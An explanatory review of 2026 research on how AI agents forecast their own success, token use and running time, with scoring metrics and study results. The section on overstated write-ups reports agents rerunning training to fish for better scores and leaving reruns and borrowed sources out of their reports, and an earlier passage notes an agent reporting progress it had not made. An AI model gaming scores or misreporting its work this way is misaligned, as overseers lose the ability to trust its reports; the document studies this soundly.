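# How AI agents misjudge the benefits and costs of their own work

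## What does an agent forecast about its own work, and how is a forecast scored?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task, such as repairing software or analysing data, over many turns by calling tools like a file editor, a terminal or a search engine. Providers charge for the text that the model reads and writes, tools take time to run, and some actions spend money directly. A self-forecast is an agent's prediction of how its own attempt at a task will go, such as its chance of success or the amount of text it will need. An accurate self-forecast would be useful because, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out, users of coding agents learn the price of a task only when it ends, and they pay even if the agent fails.

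In measurements from 2026, agents overestimate their chance of success and underestimate how much text they will use, but the leading agents mostly overestimate their running time. People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. The measurements are a poor fit for a similar bias in agents, in which they would predict the benefits of their work accurately but underestimate its costs. Whether the errors amount to an asymmetry between benefits and costs depends a good deal on what the agent forecasts and how researchers score it.

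### One coding task, turn by turn

Bai and colleagues ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, each with its code repository and tests that decide whether a fix works. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked for 31 turns on one of these problems, astropy-7336, which comes from a Python library for astronomers. A turn is one cycle in which the model reads its context, responds and receives a tool result. The model planned in turn 1. In turn 10 it opened a test file and wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, and in turn 17 it wrote another script for debugging. By turn 23 it was running the repository's tests. It ran tests again and cleaned up files in turn 28, then called a "finish" tool with a summary of the fix in turn 31.

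The model can do none of this on its own because it only produces text. It needs a harness, the software that runs its tool calls and feeds the results back. The harness in this experiment is an open platform called OpenHands. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as having no memory from one call to the next, and uses "agent" only for the model and harness together. Strictly, then, the same model in a different harness is a different agent with different costs.

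Because the model has no memory, the harness sends it the whole history again at every turn. The test file from turn 10 is still part of the input in turn 31. Providers measure all this text in tokens, units that are often part of a word, and charge different prices for different kinds. For the Claude models, Bai and colleagues compute

$$\text{cost of a turn} = N q_{\text{in}} + O q_{\text{out}} + W q_{\text{write}} + H q_{\text{read}},$$

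where $N$ counts fresh input tokens, $O$ output tokens, $W$ tokens that the provider stores in a cache for later turns, and $H$ tokens that it reads back from the cache at a steep discount. Each $q$ is a price per token. For GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, the prices at the time were \$1.25 per million fresh input tokens, \$0.125 per million cached ones and \$10 per million output tokens, with no separate charge for storing. A turn with 100,000 cached tokens, 4,000 fresh ones and 600 tokens of output would cost 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.35 cents. An agent that forecasts its total tokens correctly can therefore still get the bill wrong, if it misjudges the mix.

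Scoring a self-forecast means comparing it with a run log, which is the full record of one attempt, including its actions, token counts and outcome.

### What an agent can forecast, and when

On the benefit side, the usual target is success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define it as

$$P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I}),$$

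the probability that an agent built on model $M$ completes task $t$, given the information $\mathcal{I}$ available when someone asks. Some tasks have a numerical score instead of a pass mark. Wiedmann and colleagues had agents estimate the distances of galaxies from images, among other scientific jobs, and asked some of them to state the score they expected. Their error measure is the predicted score minus the actual one, divided by the gap between a specialist model's score and the score of the bare language model, so that tasks with different scales become comparable.

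Costs are more varied. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an internal budget, the model's own computation counted in tokens, from an external budget, which the agent commits through its actions. In its simulated warehouse, the agent buys stock over 24 weeks and has to watch dollars, weeks and storage space at once. Turns and tool calls are coarser measures of the agent's effort than tokens. Costs also include side effects, which are changes to the environment that were not part of the task. If Claude had left its temporary scripts in the astronomers' repository, they would have been a small side effect.

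Researchers ask agents for forecasts in very different ways. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asks "How long will it take you to complete this task" and requests an answer in minutes. Bai and colleagues first let the agent explore the repository and run existing tests, then require separate forecasts of input and output tokens for each phase of the work. Their prompt includes a worked example, a bug in a function that compares version numbers, with a forecast of 1,250,000 input tokens, 18,500 output tokens and a "confidence" of 0.82. The prompt explains confidence only as a number between 0 and 1. It doesn't specify what outcome the confidence refers to, such as landing within 20% of the true count, so nobody can check whether 0.82 was right.

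The timing of a forecast matters as much as its wording. Before a run, the agent has the task description and perhaps a look at the files. During the run, it also has its own history. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent states a confidence $c_t$ at step $t$, which should match $P(Y=1 \mid h_t)$, the chance that the whole attempt eventually succeeds ($Y=1$) given the history $h_t$ so far. The agent forecasts eventual success rather than the correctness of the current step because a long task has many valid paths, so there may be no single correct step. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tests agents that act in a physical or simulated space, similarly distinguishes judging how much of a task is complete now from forecasting how much will be complete at the end, which depends on actions the agent has yet to take.

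*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) defines $S_k$ as the number of tokens spent after $k$ calls to the model and $R_k$ as the number still to come, so the total is $T = S_k + R_k$. An updated forecast of the total adds an estimate of $R_k$ to the known $S_k$. Late in a run, when most of the total is already known, this forecast can look accurate even if the estimate of $R_k$ is poor. Suppose a run has used 900,000 tokens and will need another 100,000, but the agent expects only 50,000 more. Its forecast of the total is 95% of the actual figure, although it has predicted only half of the remaining tokens.

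An agent can still forecast success after a run, as long as nobody has run the final tests. Kaddour and colleagues give an example in which an agent put the chance of success at 72% before any work, 78% partway through and 92% after seeing the finished fix. Another agent, told to look for flaws, put it at 85%, but the fix failed. An agent asked afterwards how long a run took is recalling or reconstructing the answer, not forecasting it, because the run log already contains it.

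In these studies, "self" does not always mean the same run. Kaddour and colleagues use a separate agent as the forecaster, on the same model as the worker and with read-only access to the code. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compare each forecast with a separate run in the same harness. Lin and colleagues ask the agent about its own run, but they record the run first and then replay the log up to each turn, so that the tokens used for forecasting do not add to the cost being studied. Using a separate run matters because an agent's results can vary between runs. Wiedmann and colleagues repeated each configuration of model, instructions and time limit five times, and in 42% of cases the agent finished on some attempts and not on others. Even an ideal forecaster would be wrong about many individual runs, so the scores below are meaningful only over a set of tasks.

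### Scoring a forecast of success

An agent's forecasts are calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, if an agent gives each of ten tasks a 0.7 chance of success and completes seven, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated (adapted from Lane, 2025, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*). A single forecast of 0.7 can't show calibration, because the task either succeeds or fails.

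The simplest measure of a departure from calibration is overconfidence, the mean predicted success rate minus the actual rate. With forecasts $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) on $N$ tasks,

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i).$$

For example, suppose an agent forecasts its probability of success on four tasks as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and succeeds on the first and third. Its mean forecast is 0.75 and its success rate is 0.5, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

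The Brier score is the mean squared error of the same forecasts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

In the example, the agent's Brier score is (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.36)/4 = 0.275. Lower is better, so a forecaster who said 0.5 every time would beat the agent with a score of 0.25. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

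Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between mean forecast and success rate in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ forecasts with success rate $\text{acc}_m$ and mean forecast $\text{conf}_m$. The choice of bins affects the result. With 0.9 and 0.8 in one bin and 0.7 and 0.6 in another, the gaps are 0.35 and 0.15 and the ECE is 0.25. With a bin for each forecast it rises to 0.45, on identical data. That is an extreme case, but binning is a real weakness of the measure. Another is that the dull forecaster gets a perfect ECE of zero for repeating the average success rate.

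Overconfidence is the first number to check for optimism, because neither the Brier score nor ECE shows whether forecasts are too high or too low. *OptimismBench* (2026) notes that a model with a given ECE could be uniformly optimistic, uniformly pessimistic or neither. In data from Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's ECE barely changed between the halfway point of its runs (0.19) and the three-quarter point (0.21), while its mean forecast went from 10 points too high to 10 points too low.

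All of this leaves out discrimination, the ability to give higher forecasts to the tasks that do succeed. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}),$$

with $p^{+}$ the forecast for a random success and $p^{-}$ the forecast for a random failure. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Pick one success and one failure at random and bet that the success had the higher forecast; AUROC is how often the bet wins, and 0.5 is a coin flip. The four-task example has two successes (0.9 and 0.7) and two failures (0.8 and 0.6), hence four pairs. The success has the higher forecast in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

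Subtracting 0.25 from every forecast removes the overconfidence and improves the Brier score to about 0.21, but the AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order of the forecasts has not changed. An agent can therefore be very overconfident and still rank its tasks usefully. The dull forecaster has no bias but cannot rank tasks at all.

### Scoring a forecast of cost

Token counts and minutes have no upper limit and range over orders of magnitude, so ratios suit them better than differences. The forecast ratio is $F_i/A_i$, the forecast cost of task $i$ divided by its actual cost. Below 1, the agent underestimated. To average ratios over tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko use the geometric mean,

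$$\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\frac{F_i}{A_i}\Bigr),$$

which treats half and double as equal and opposite errors. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 have a geometric mean of 1, whereas the ordinary mean is 1.25 and would suggest an overestimate. They also report a typical miss regardless of direction, the geometric mean of whichever is larger, $F_i/A_i$ or $A_i/F_i$. For the same two tasks that comes to 2. The forecasts show no bias and are still off by a factor of two each time.

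Many papers report the correlation between forecast and actual cost instead, usually Pearson's coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (F_i - \bar F)(A_i - \bar A)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (F_i - \bar F)^2 \, \sum_i (A_i - \bar A)^2}}.$$

Here $\bar F$ and $\bar A$ are the means. If three tasks take 200,000, 1 million and 3 million tokens, and the agent forecasts 20,000, 100,000 and 300,000, every forecast is ten times too low. Substituting $F_i = A_i/10$ into the formula puts a factor of one tenth in both the numerator and the denominator, where it cancels, leaving $r = 1$. Although the correlation is perfect, anyone who budgets from these forecasts will run out of money a tenth of the way through the work.

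In practice, agents' forecasts can correlate with the actual values and still be mostly too high or mostly too low. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked GPT-5 how long each of 68 tasks would take. Its answers correlated moderately with the actual times ($r = 0.55$), but the median answer was about six times too long. Bai and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.39 between forecast and actual token counts. They had to plot the forecasts against the actual counts to see that most were too low, because a correlation doesn't show the direction of error.

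Ofengenden and Andriushchenko handle the two things together by fitting a line to the logarithms,

$$\log F = \alpha + \beta \log A + \varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ for the scatter around the line. A slope $\beta$ of 1 means that forecasts grow in proportion to the actual cost, and a steady bias then shows up in the intercept $\alpha$. The agent that is always ten times too low has $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = -\log 10$. If it gave the same figure for every task, $\beta$ would be 0.

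Some experiments ask for a range in place of a single number. Interval coverage is the share of predicted ranges that contain the actual value, and 90% ranges ought to contain it 90% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues had agents state a 5th and a 95th percentile for their total tokens before starting, and only 52.7% of the outcomes fell between the two. Coverage alone is easy to game, however, because a range from zero to a billion tokens never misses. Lin and colleagues therefore multiply coverage by a term for tightness. If $R$ is the actual remaining cost and the range runs from $a$ to $b$, the score is

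$$\mathbf{1}[a \le R \le b]\cdot\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \frac{b-a}{R}\Bigr),$$

where the first factor is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. With 1,000 tokens left to spend, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. A range of 500 to 1,500 also contains the answer but scores 0, because it is as wide as the answer itself. Coverage resembles ECE in one respect: a miss counts the same whether the actual cost lay above the range or below it.

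### Two versions of the asymmetry claim

The guess about benefits and costs has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that agents forecast benefits accurately but forecast costs too low. If so, overconfidence should be near zero and forecast ratios should be below 1. Researchers can test these predictions separately, and clear overconfidence would be enough to refute the strong version. The weak version allows both kinds of forecast to be optimistic but holds that the error in costs is larger.

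It is hard to say whether an agent misjudges its success or its token use by more, because the two errors are measured in different units. Suppose an agent overstates its success rate by 38 percentage points and forecasts 0.4 times the tokens it actually uses. Percentage points can't be converted into a ratio of tokens. The success error can also be written as a ratio, but that ratio is capped because a probability cannot exceed 1. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time can overstate its success by a factor of at most 2.9, and one that succeeds 95% of the time by a factor of at most about 1.05, whereas a token forecast can be too low by a factor of a hundred. As agents get better at their tasks, the largest possible overstatement of success therefore shrinks on this scale, even if their judgement does not improve.

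A fairer comparison converts both errors into a quantity that somebody cares about, such as the expected net value of an attempt, $pB - C$, where $p$ is the chance of success, $B$ is the value of a success in dollars and $C$ is the mean cost of an attempt. The mean matters because a few very expensive runs can pull it well above the cost of a typical one. The formula assumes that a failure has no value but does no harm, so it leaves out side effects and the time someone spends discovering that the work is wrong.

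The other candidate is the cost per success, $C/p$. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives it for language models in general. If each attempt costs $C$ and succeeds independently with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. At $p = 0$ the cost per success is infinite, because no attempt succeeds. The derivation assumes that someone can recognise a success and stop paying for retries. It also applies to one problem at a time. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others, its average $p$ is 0.5 and the formula gives a cost of $2C$ per success, but no number of retries will solve the other half.

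An example shows how much the two scales can differ. Suppose a success is worth \$20, the agent forecasts $p = 0.73$ and $C = \$2$, and the true values are $p = 0.35$ and $C = \$5$. Kaddour and colleagues measured these two probabilities for one coding agent, but the dollar amounts are invented.

| | Forecast | Actual | Total error | From success | From cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net value, $pB - C$ | \$12.60 | \$2.00 | \$10.60 | \$7.60 | \$3.00 |
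| Cost per success, $C/p$ | \$2.74 | \$14.29 | 5.2 times | 2.1 times | 2.5 times |

On the first scale, the errors add. Overconfidence about success accounts for $0.38 \times \$20 = \$7.60$ and underestimating the cost for \$3.00, so the success error is more than twice as large. On the second scale, the errors multiply. The actual cost per success is 5.2 times the forecast. Overconfidence contributes a factor of 0.73/0.35 ≈ 2.1 and underestimating the cost a factor of 5/2 = 2.5, so the cost error is larger. The weak claim is therefore false on one scale and true on the other, for the same agent and forecasts.

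Net value also depends on $B$, the value of a success. The success error grows in proportion to $B$ while the cost error stays at \$3.00, and the two are equal when a success is worth about \$7.90. Below that value, the cost error is larger on both scales. If a success is worth only \$5, the agent's forecasts imply a gain of \$1.65 per attempt, but it actually loses an average of \$3.25.

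## How well do agents predict their own success?

The two probabilities in that example come from an agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model from OpenAI. Kaddour and colleagues tested it and agents built on two other models on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose fixes change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Each attempt took up to about 15 minutes. The separate forecasting agent gave an estimate before each attempt, at three points during it, and after the fix was finished.

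| Model | Actual success | Mean forecast before the run | Mean estimate after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% |

All six average forecasts are at least 34 points too high. Google's Gemini 3 Pro forecast almost certain success before nearly every run, so its forecasts could hardly distinguish harder tasks from easier ones. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are also poor. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.33 before the run and 0.40 after it. Forecasting its true success rate for every task would have scored about 0.23, and forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The other two models also did worse than 0.25 both times.

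Kaddour and colleagues also counted confident mistakes in each direction, across all models and methods. Of the forecasts on tasks that failed, 62% were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts on tasks that passed were below 0.3. This gap mostly reflects general overconfidence rather than a specific difficulty in recognizing failure. A forecaster who said 0.75 every time would get 100% on the first count and 0% on the second.

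### Stronger agents and easier tasks

SWE-bench Pro was hard for all three models, and an agent that usually fails can easily overestimate its chances. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared agents with a wider range of ability on command-line tasks, such as configuring systems and repairing repositories. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). Each model saw only a task's description and estimated its chance of success as a single number, and the researchers averaged five such estimates. They then collected up to 32 attempts at each task, which gives a much better estimate of the true chance of success than one attempt does.

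GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-9B has nine billion parameters, and Tmax-9B is a version of it with extra training for terminal work. Both can run on a consumer device. The last column of the table shows the failure rate implied by the forecasts divided by the actual failure rate.

| Model | Benchmark | Actual success | Mean forecast | Overconfidence | Expected failures / actual failures |
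|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 points | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 points | 60% |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 points | 51% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 points | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 points | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 points | 48% |

In percentage points, GLM-5.2 is clearly the least overconfident, but it also fails least, which limits how overconfident it can be. On TBLite, its forecasts imply 14 failures per 100 tasks, when there were 27. Tmax-9B's forecasts imply 23, when there were 45, so for both models the forecasts imply about half as many failures as occurred. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, this proportion is slightly higher for Tmax-9B than for GLM-5.2. For forecasts made before the run on SWE-bench Pro, it is 46% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 49% for Claude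 Opus 4.5, but only about 1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Most of these agents expect roughly half as many failures as they have. Even GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite, 0.21, is no better than the 0.20 it would get by predicting its average success rate for every task.

The accuracy of the forecasts varies by model and task. On a task about authentication tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast only 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so its forecasts are sometimes low for tasks it usually fails.

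*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate on 1,140 Python tasks that each called for a single answer, even though the prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to "a very costly mistake". Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no trend. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would succeed. The result is therefore a weak guide to current agents, which normally reason before they answer.

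*EmbodiedMonitor* tested eight models from autumn 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 household tasks in a simulator. Some tasks were as simple as waving, while others had several parts, such as washing one's face and then eating bread. Before starting, the agent listed which of the task's requirements it would have met by the end. The agents generally predicted near-complete success and fell well short of it. This was partly because the simulator injected at least one failure, such as making the agent drop an object, in about half of the runs, and no agent could have known when that would happen. But even after the run, when they had the full history and the final view of the room, the agents generally overestimated how much they had done. Higher-tier models weren't always better than lower-tier ones from the same family. GPT-6.1 Terra beat Sol, and Claude Haiku 5.5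 beat Sonnet 5.5, both at doing the tasks and at assessing their own progress.

### Do agents expect the right tasks to fail?

There is only weak evidence that agents can predict their own success on SWE-bench Pro. For forecasts made before the run, Kaddour and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75), 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, there are too few data to rule out that the forecasts rank tasks no better than chance (0.5).

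The estimates after the run were slightly worse, even though the agent could now see the finished fix, at 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex (0.46 to 0.70), 0.55 for Claude (0.42 to 0.67) and 0.51 for Gemini. All three models got worse, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case the task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the run, the forecaster put the chance of success at 45% because the fix needed an exact internal name from Chromium, the underlying browser engine, and the agent had no reference to look it up in. After seeing a tidy-looking fix, which in fact failed, the forecaster raised its estimate to 82%.

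A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much. Before the run, all three models' estimated chances of success fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

Results are somewhat better in larger samples. On the 1,140 Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that most models ranked tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except again in the Claude family. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, the confidence that agents stated before the run had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87. That is much higher than on SWE-bench Pro, but the two results aren't really comparable. The household tasks in *EmbodiedMonitor* range from a single gesture to long sequences, and tasks that differ so much in difficulty are easier to rank. The agents also stated their confidence that their list of completed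 requirements would be exactly right, which is not quite the same as the probability of success.

### Forecasts during the run

More information ought to make forecasts better. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run, and the averages fell every time:

| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
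| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Average confidence moved closer to the actual success rate for a while, but not because the forecasters had identified which runs were failing. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's, and the averages for successful and failed runs stayed within 0.05 of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (by 0.46) than in failed ones (by 0.38). A user who stopped every run in which confidence dropped sharply would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Only Gemini became better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

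Claude's average estimate then rose from 17% at the three-quarter point to 61% once the fix was finished. A jump that large suggests that the estimate depends heavily on what the forecaster sees. An unfinished run contains failed attempts and unresolved problems, while a finished fix looks clean. The prompts also differed, since the one for unfinished runs told the forecaster to look for signs of confusion.

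In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. They asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, counting different reasoning settings separately, for a forecast after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent rarely reached its limit of 70 calls, so the forecasts were almost entirely about ability rather than the risk of running out of calls. Every Claude Sonnet model grew more confident, and therefore more overconfident, as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, although the prompt told all the models that the researchers were evaluating the accuracy of their forecasts, not their success at the task.

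The Sonnet models' forecasts first became better at separating successes from failures, then became worse than at the start. Confidence rose quickly on tasks the agent went on to solve, which widened the gap between those tasks and the ones it failed. Confidence then rose slowly on the failed tasks too, and the gap closed.

One likely reason confidence rose in one study and fell in the other is that different agents made the forecasts. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the working agent made the forecast in the middle of its own conversation, while in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, a separate agent made it by reading the working agent's log. The models and the difficulty of the tasks also differed, and neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the results don't support a general claim that agents gain or lose confidence as they work. Both studies do show that a change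 in confidence is poor evidence of how a run is going.

*EmbodiedMonitor* looks more closely at how forecasts go wrong from turn to turn. Agents left their forecast of the outcome unchanged 87.5% of the time, and nine in ten of these forecasts were that the agent would meet every requirement. When agents did revise a forecast, it usually became more accurate. But they also raised their confidence after reporting progress they had not made. In one run, an agent told to eat bread picked up an aubergine and ate it, reporting progress after each step with confidence of 99% and 96%. Late in the runs, agents overestimated the share of the task they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points.

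Measures other than a stated probability don't give an early warning either. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested established measures of a model's uncertainty on research tasks that needed at least 11 steps, with five models and three benchmarks. The measures predicted failure only weakly until the run was 80% to 90% complete, when the agent had already spent most of the money. They then improved sharply. Agents on such tasks often abandon one line of search and start another, so an uncertain stretch early in the run may have little to do with the final answer.

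### Judging finished work

After the run, the agent no longer has to predict its own actions, only recognise whether the work is right. Suvarna and colleagues tested this by giving each model 32 logs of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts at a task and having it pick the one most likely to have passed. On TBLite, random picks passed 42% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B's picks 54% and GLM-5.2's 65%. A perfect judge would have reached 85%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful, although only one was.

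Kaddour and colleagues tested whether agents favour their own work by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each judge both models' fixes on 25 tasks. Both judges rated GPT-5.2-Codex's fixes higher. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own fixes an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT-5.2-Codex's fixes 91% and its own 72%. GPT-5.2-Codex solved more of the full set of tasks, so these ratings may reflect the quality of the fixes rather than a preference for the judge's own work. All four averages were too high. Telling the judge to look for bugs lowers such estimates but leaves them too high.

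### Nine contracts

The second experiment by Barkan and colleagues tested whether overconfidence leads to bad decisions. A model received nine offers in a row, each to write a Python function. It could decline, or accept and earn \$1 if its code was correct or lose \$1 if it wasn't. Before deciding, it estimated its chance of success. Afterwards it was told the result and its total profit, and this history stayed in its context for later offers.

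The researchers drew the tasks from two pools, one that all the models in the original test could solve and one that they all failed. Nine offers can come from the two pools in $2^9 = 512$ different orders, and the experiment included each order once, so half of all offers were worth accepting. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would break even on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of \$0.50 per offer.

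By the ninth offer, every model still forecast an average success rate above 50%, even though half of the earlier tasks were ones it could not do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, accepted almost as many contracts as before, and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat but became much choosier, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth one, and its profits rose. Its forecasts already contained some information about which tasks it could do, so being choosier helped even though it had not become any better at telling good offers from bad.

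Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the forecasts. Their first piece of evidence is that each model behaved as if it had a cut-off, accepting offers above a certain forecast and declining those below it. Nearly all decisions fitted this pattern. The cut-off also reveals the model's attitude to risk. Let $w$ be the profit so far, $u(w)$ the value that the model places on it, and $p_T$ the cut-off. At the cut-off the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

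$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w),$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{u(w+1)-u(w)}{u(w)-u(w-1)} = \frac{1-p_T}{p_T}.$$

A model that aimed only to maximize average profit would have a cut-off of 0.5 and value each dollar equally. A model with a cut-off of 0.7 is cautious, because it values the next dollar only 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 times as much as the last one. All the models were cautious in this sense, but the forecasts they compared with their cut-offs were the problem. If a model with a cut-off of 0.7 forecasts a 0.8 chance of success on a task it can't do, it accepts the task, expecting to gain \$0.60 on average, and loses \$1.

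The second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Barkan and colleagues point out that the value functions they calculated all rise with profit, as a rational agent's should, but any function calculated this way has to rise, because the right-hand side of the last equation is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 1. The cut-offs are the real evidence, but even they may only reflect decisions that followed from the forecasts just written, since the models gave both in a single line, forecast first, with no hidden reasoning. It's safer to call the decisions consistent with the forecasts than rational. Either way, an agent that acts on inflated forecasts will take on work it should turn down.

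### Forecasts of a score

Many tasks have no pass mark, and the benefit is a score, a profit or a gain in an experiment. Few studies seem to have tested how well agents forecast such quantities. Even the contract experiment recorded probabilities and decisions, not expected profits. The best evidence comes from Wiedmann and colleagues' scientific tasks, where some agents had to state their expected score when they submitted their answer. The agents made these estimates after finishing the work, so the results don't show whether they could have predicted their scores before starting.

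On average, the agents expected higher scores than they got. The smallest of three Qwen3.5 models overestimated more than the two larger ones, and letting the agents reason between actions made almost no difference. Giving them a full recipe for the task greatly reduced both the average error and its spread. The agents may have misjudged their scores partly because they barely checked their results. In about three quarters of runs they checked only that the answer had the right format, and telling them to verify their work hardly changed this. A tool that revealed the true score on request sharply reduced the error.

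The size of the error is hard to interpret because Wiedmann and colleagues divide it by the gap between the specialist's and the bare model's scores, which varies widely between tasks. For galaxy distances, the bare model did so badly that the gap is 3.45, so an agent that expected 0.7 and scored 0 would have a scaled error of only 0.20. In an RNA-folding task, the gap is 0.735, so the same mistake would give a scaled error of 0.95. The average also leaves out runs that never produced an answer, which made up 38% of the RNA runs. An agent asked to predict its score in advance would have had to account for the chance of such a failure.

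On one task, the agents' choice of tool also implied a poor forecast of benefit, although they were not asked for a numerical one. The task had 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy. The language model alone would have answered 97% correctly, while a specialist astronomy model available to the agents scored 67%. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and scored about 69%. Wiedmann and colleagues do not settle whether the agents assumed that a specialist must be better or never thought to test their own answers.

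### Overstated write-ups

Agents may also exaggerate what they have achieved when they report on it, which is easy to confuse with an overconfident forecast. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither agent had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

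Both agents claimed more than that in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. If chance varies a run's score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 wrote in its log that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up. Both also presented their methods as more novel than they were. In a later test, GPT-6 Astra, which already knew of the human method, built its own from a partial copy of it and did not mention the source.

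The logs show that both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye consider this a likely case of reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score in ways that defeat the score's purpose, although they can't tell how much of it was deliberate. The agents had the relevant facts and left most of them out of their write-ups, whereas an agent that forecasts 73% and succeeds 35% of the time may simply be wrong about something it can't know yet. If an agent's write-up were the only record of the outcome, an inflated report could make an inflated forecast look accurate.

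## What do agent runs cost, and why do budgets overrun?

The cost of a run is easier to check than what it achieved, because providers count every token they bill for. Bai and colleagues ran each of their eight models four times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 16,000 runs. On average, a run used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single question about code and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Most of the difference was input tokens, because the agents wrote fairly little but read the same text over and over.

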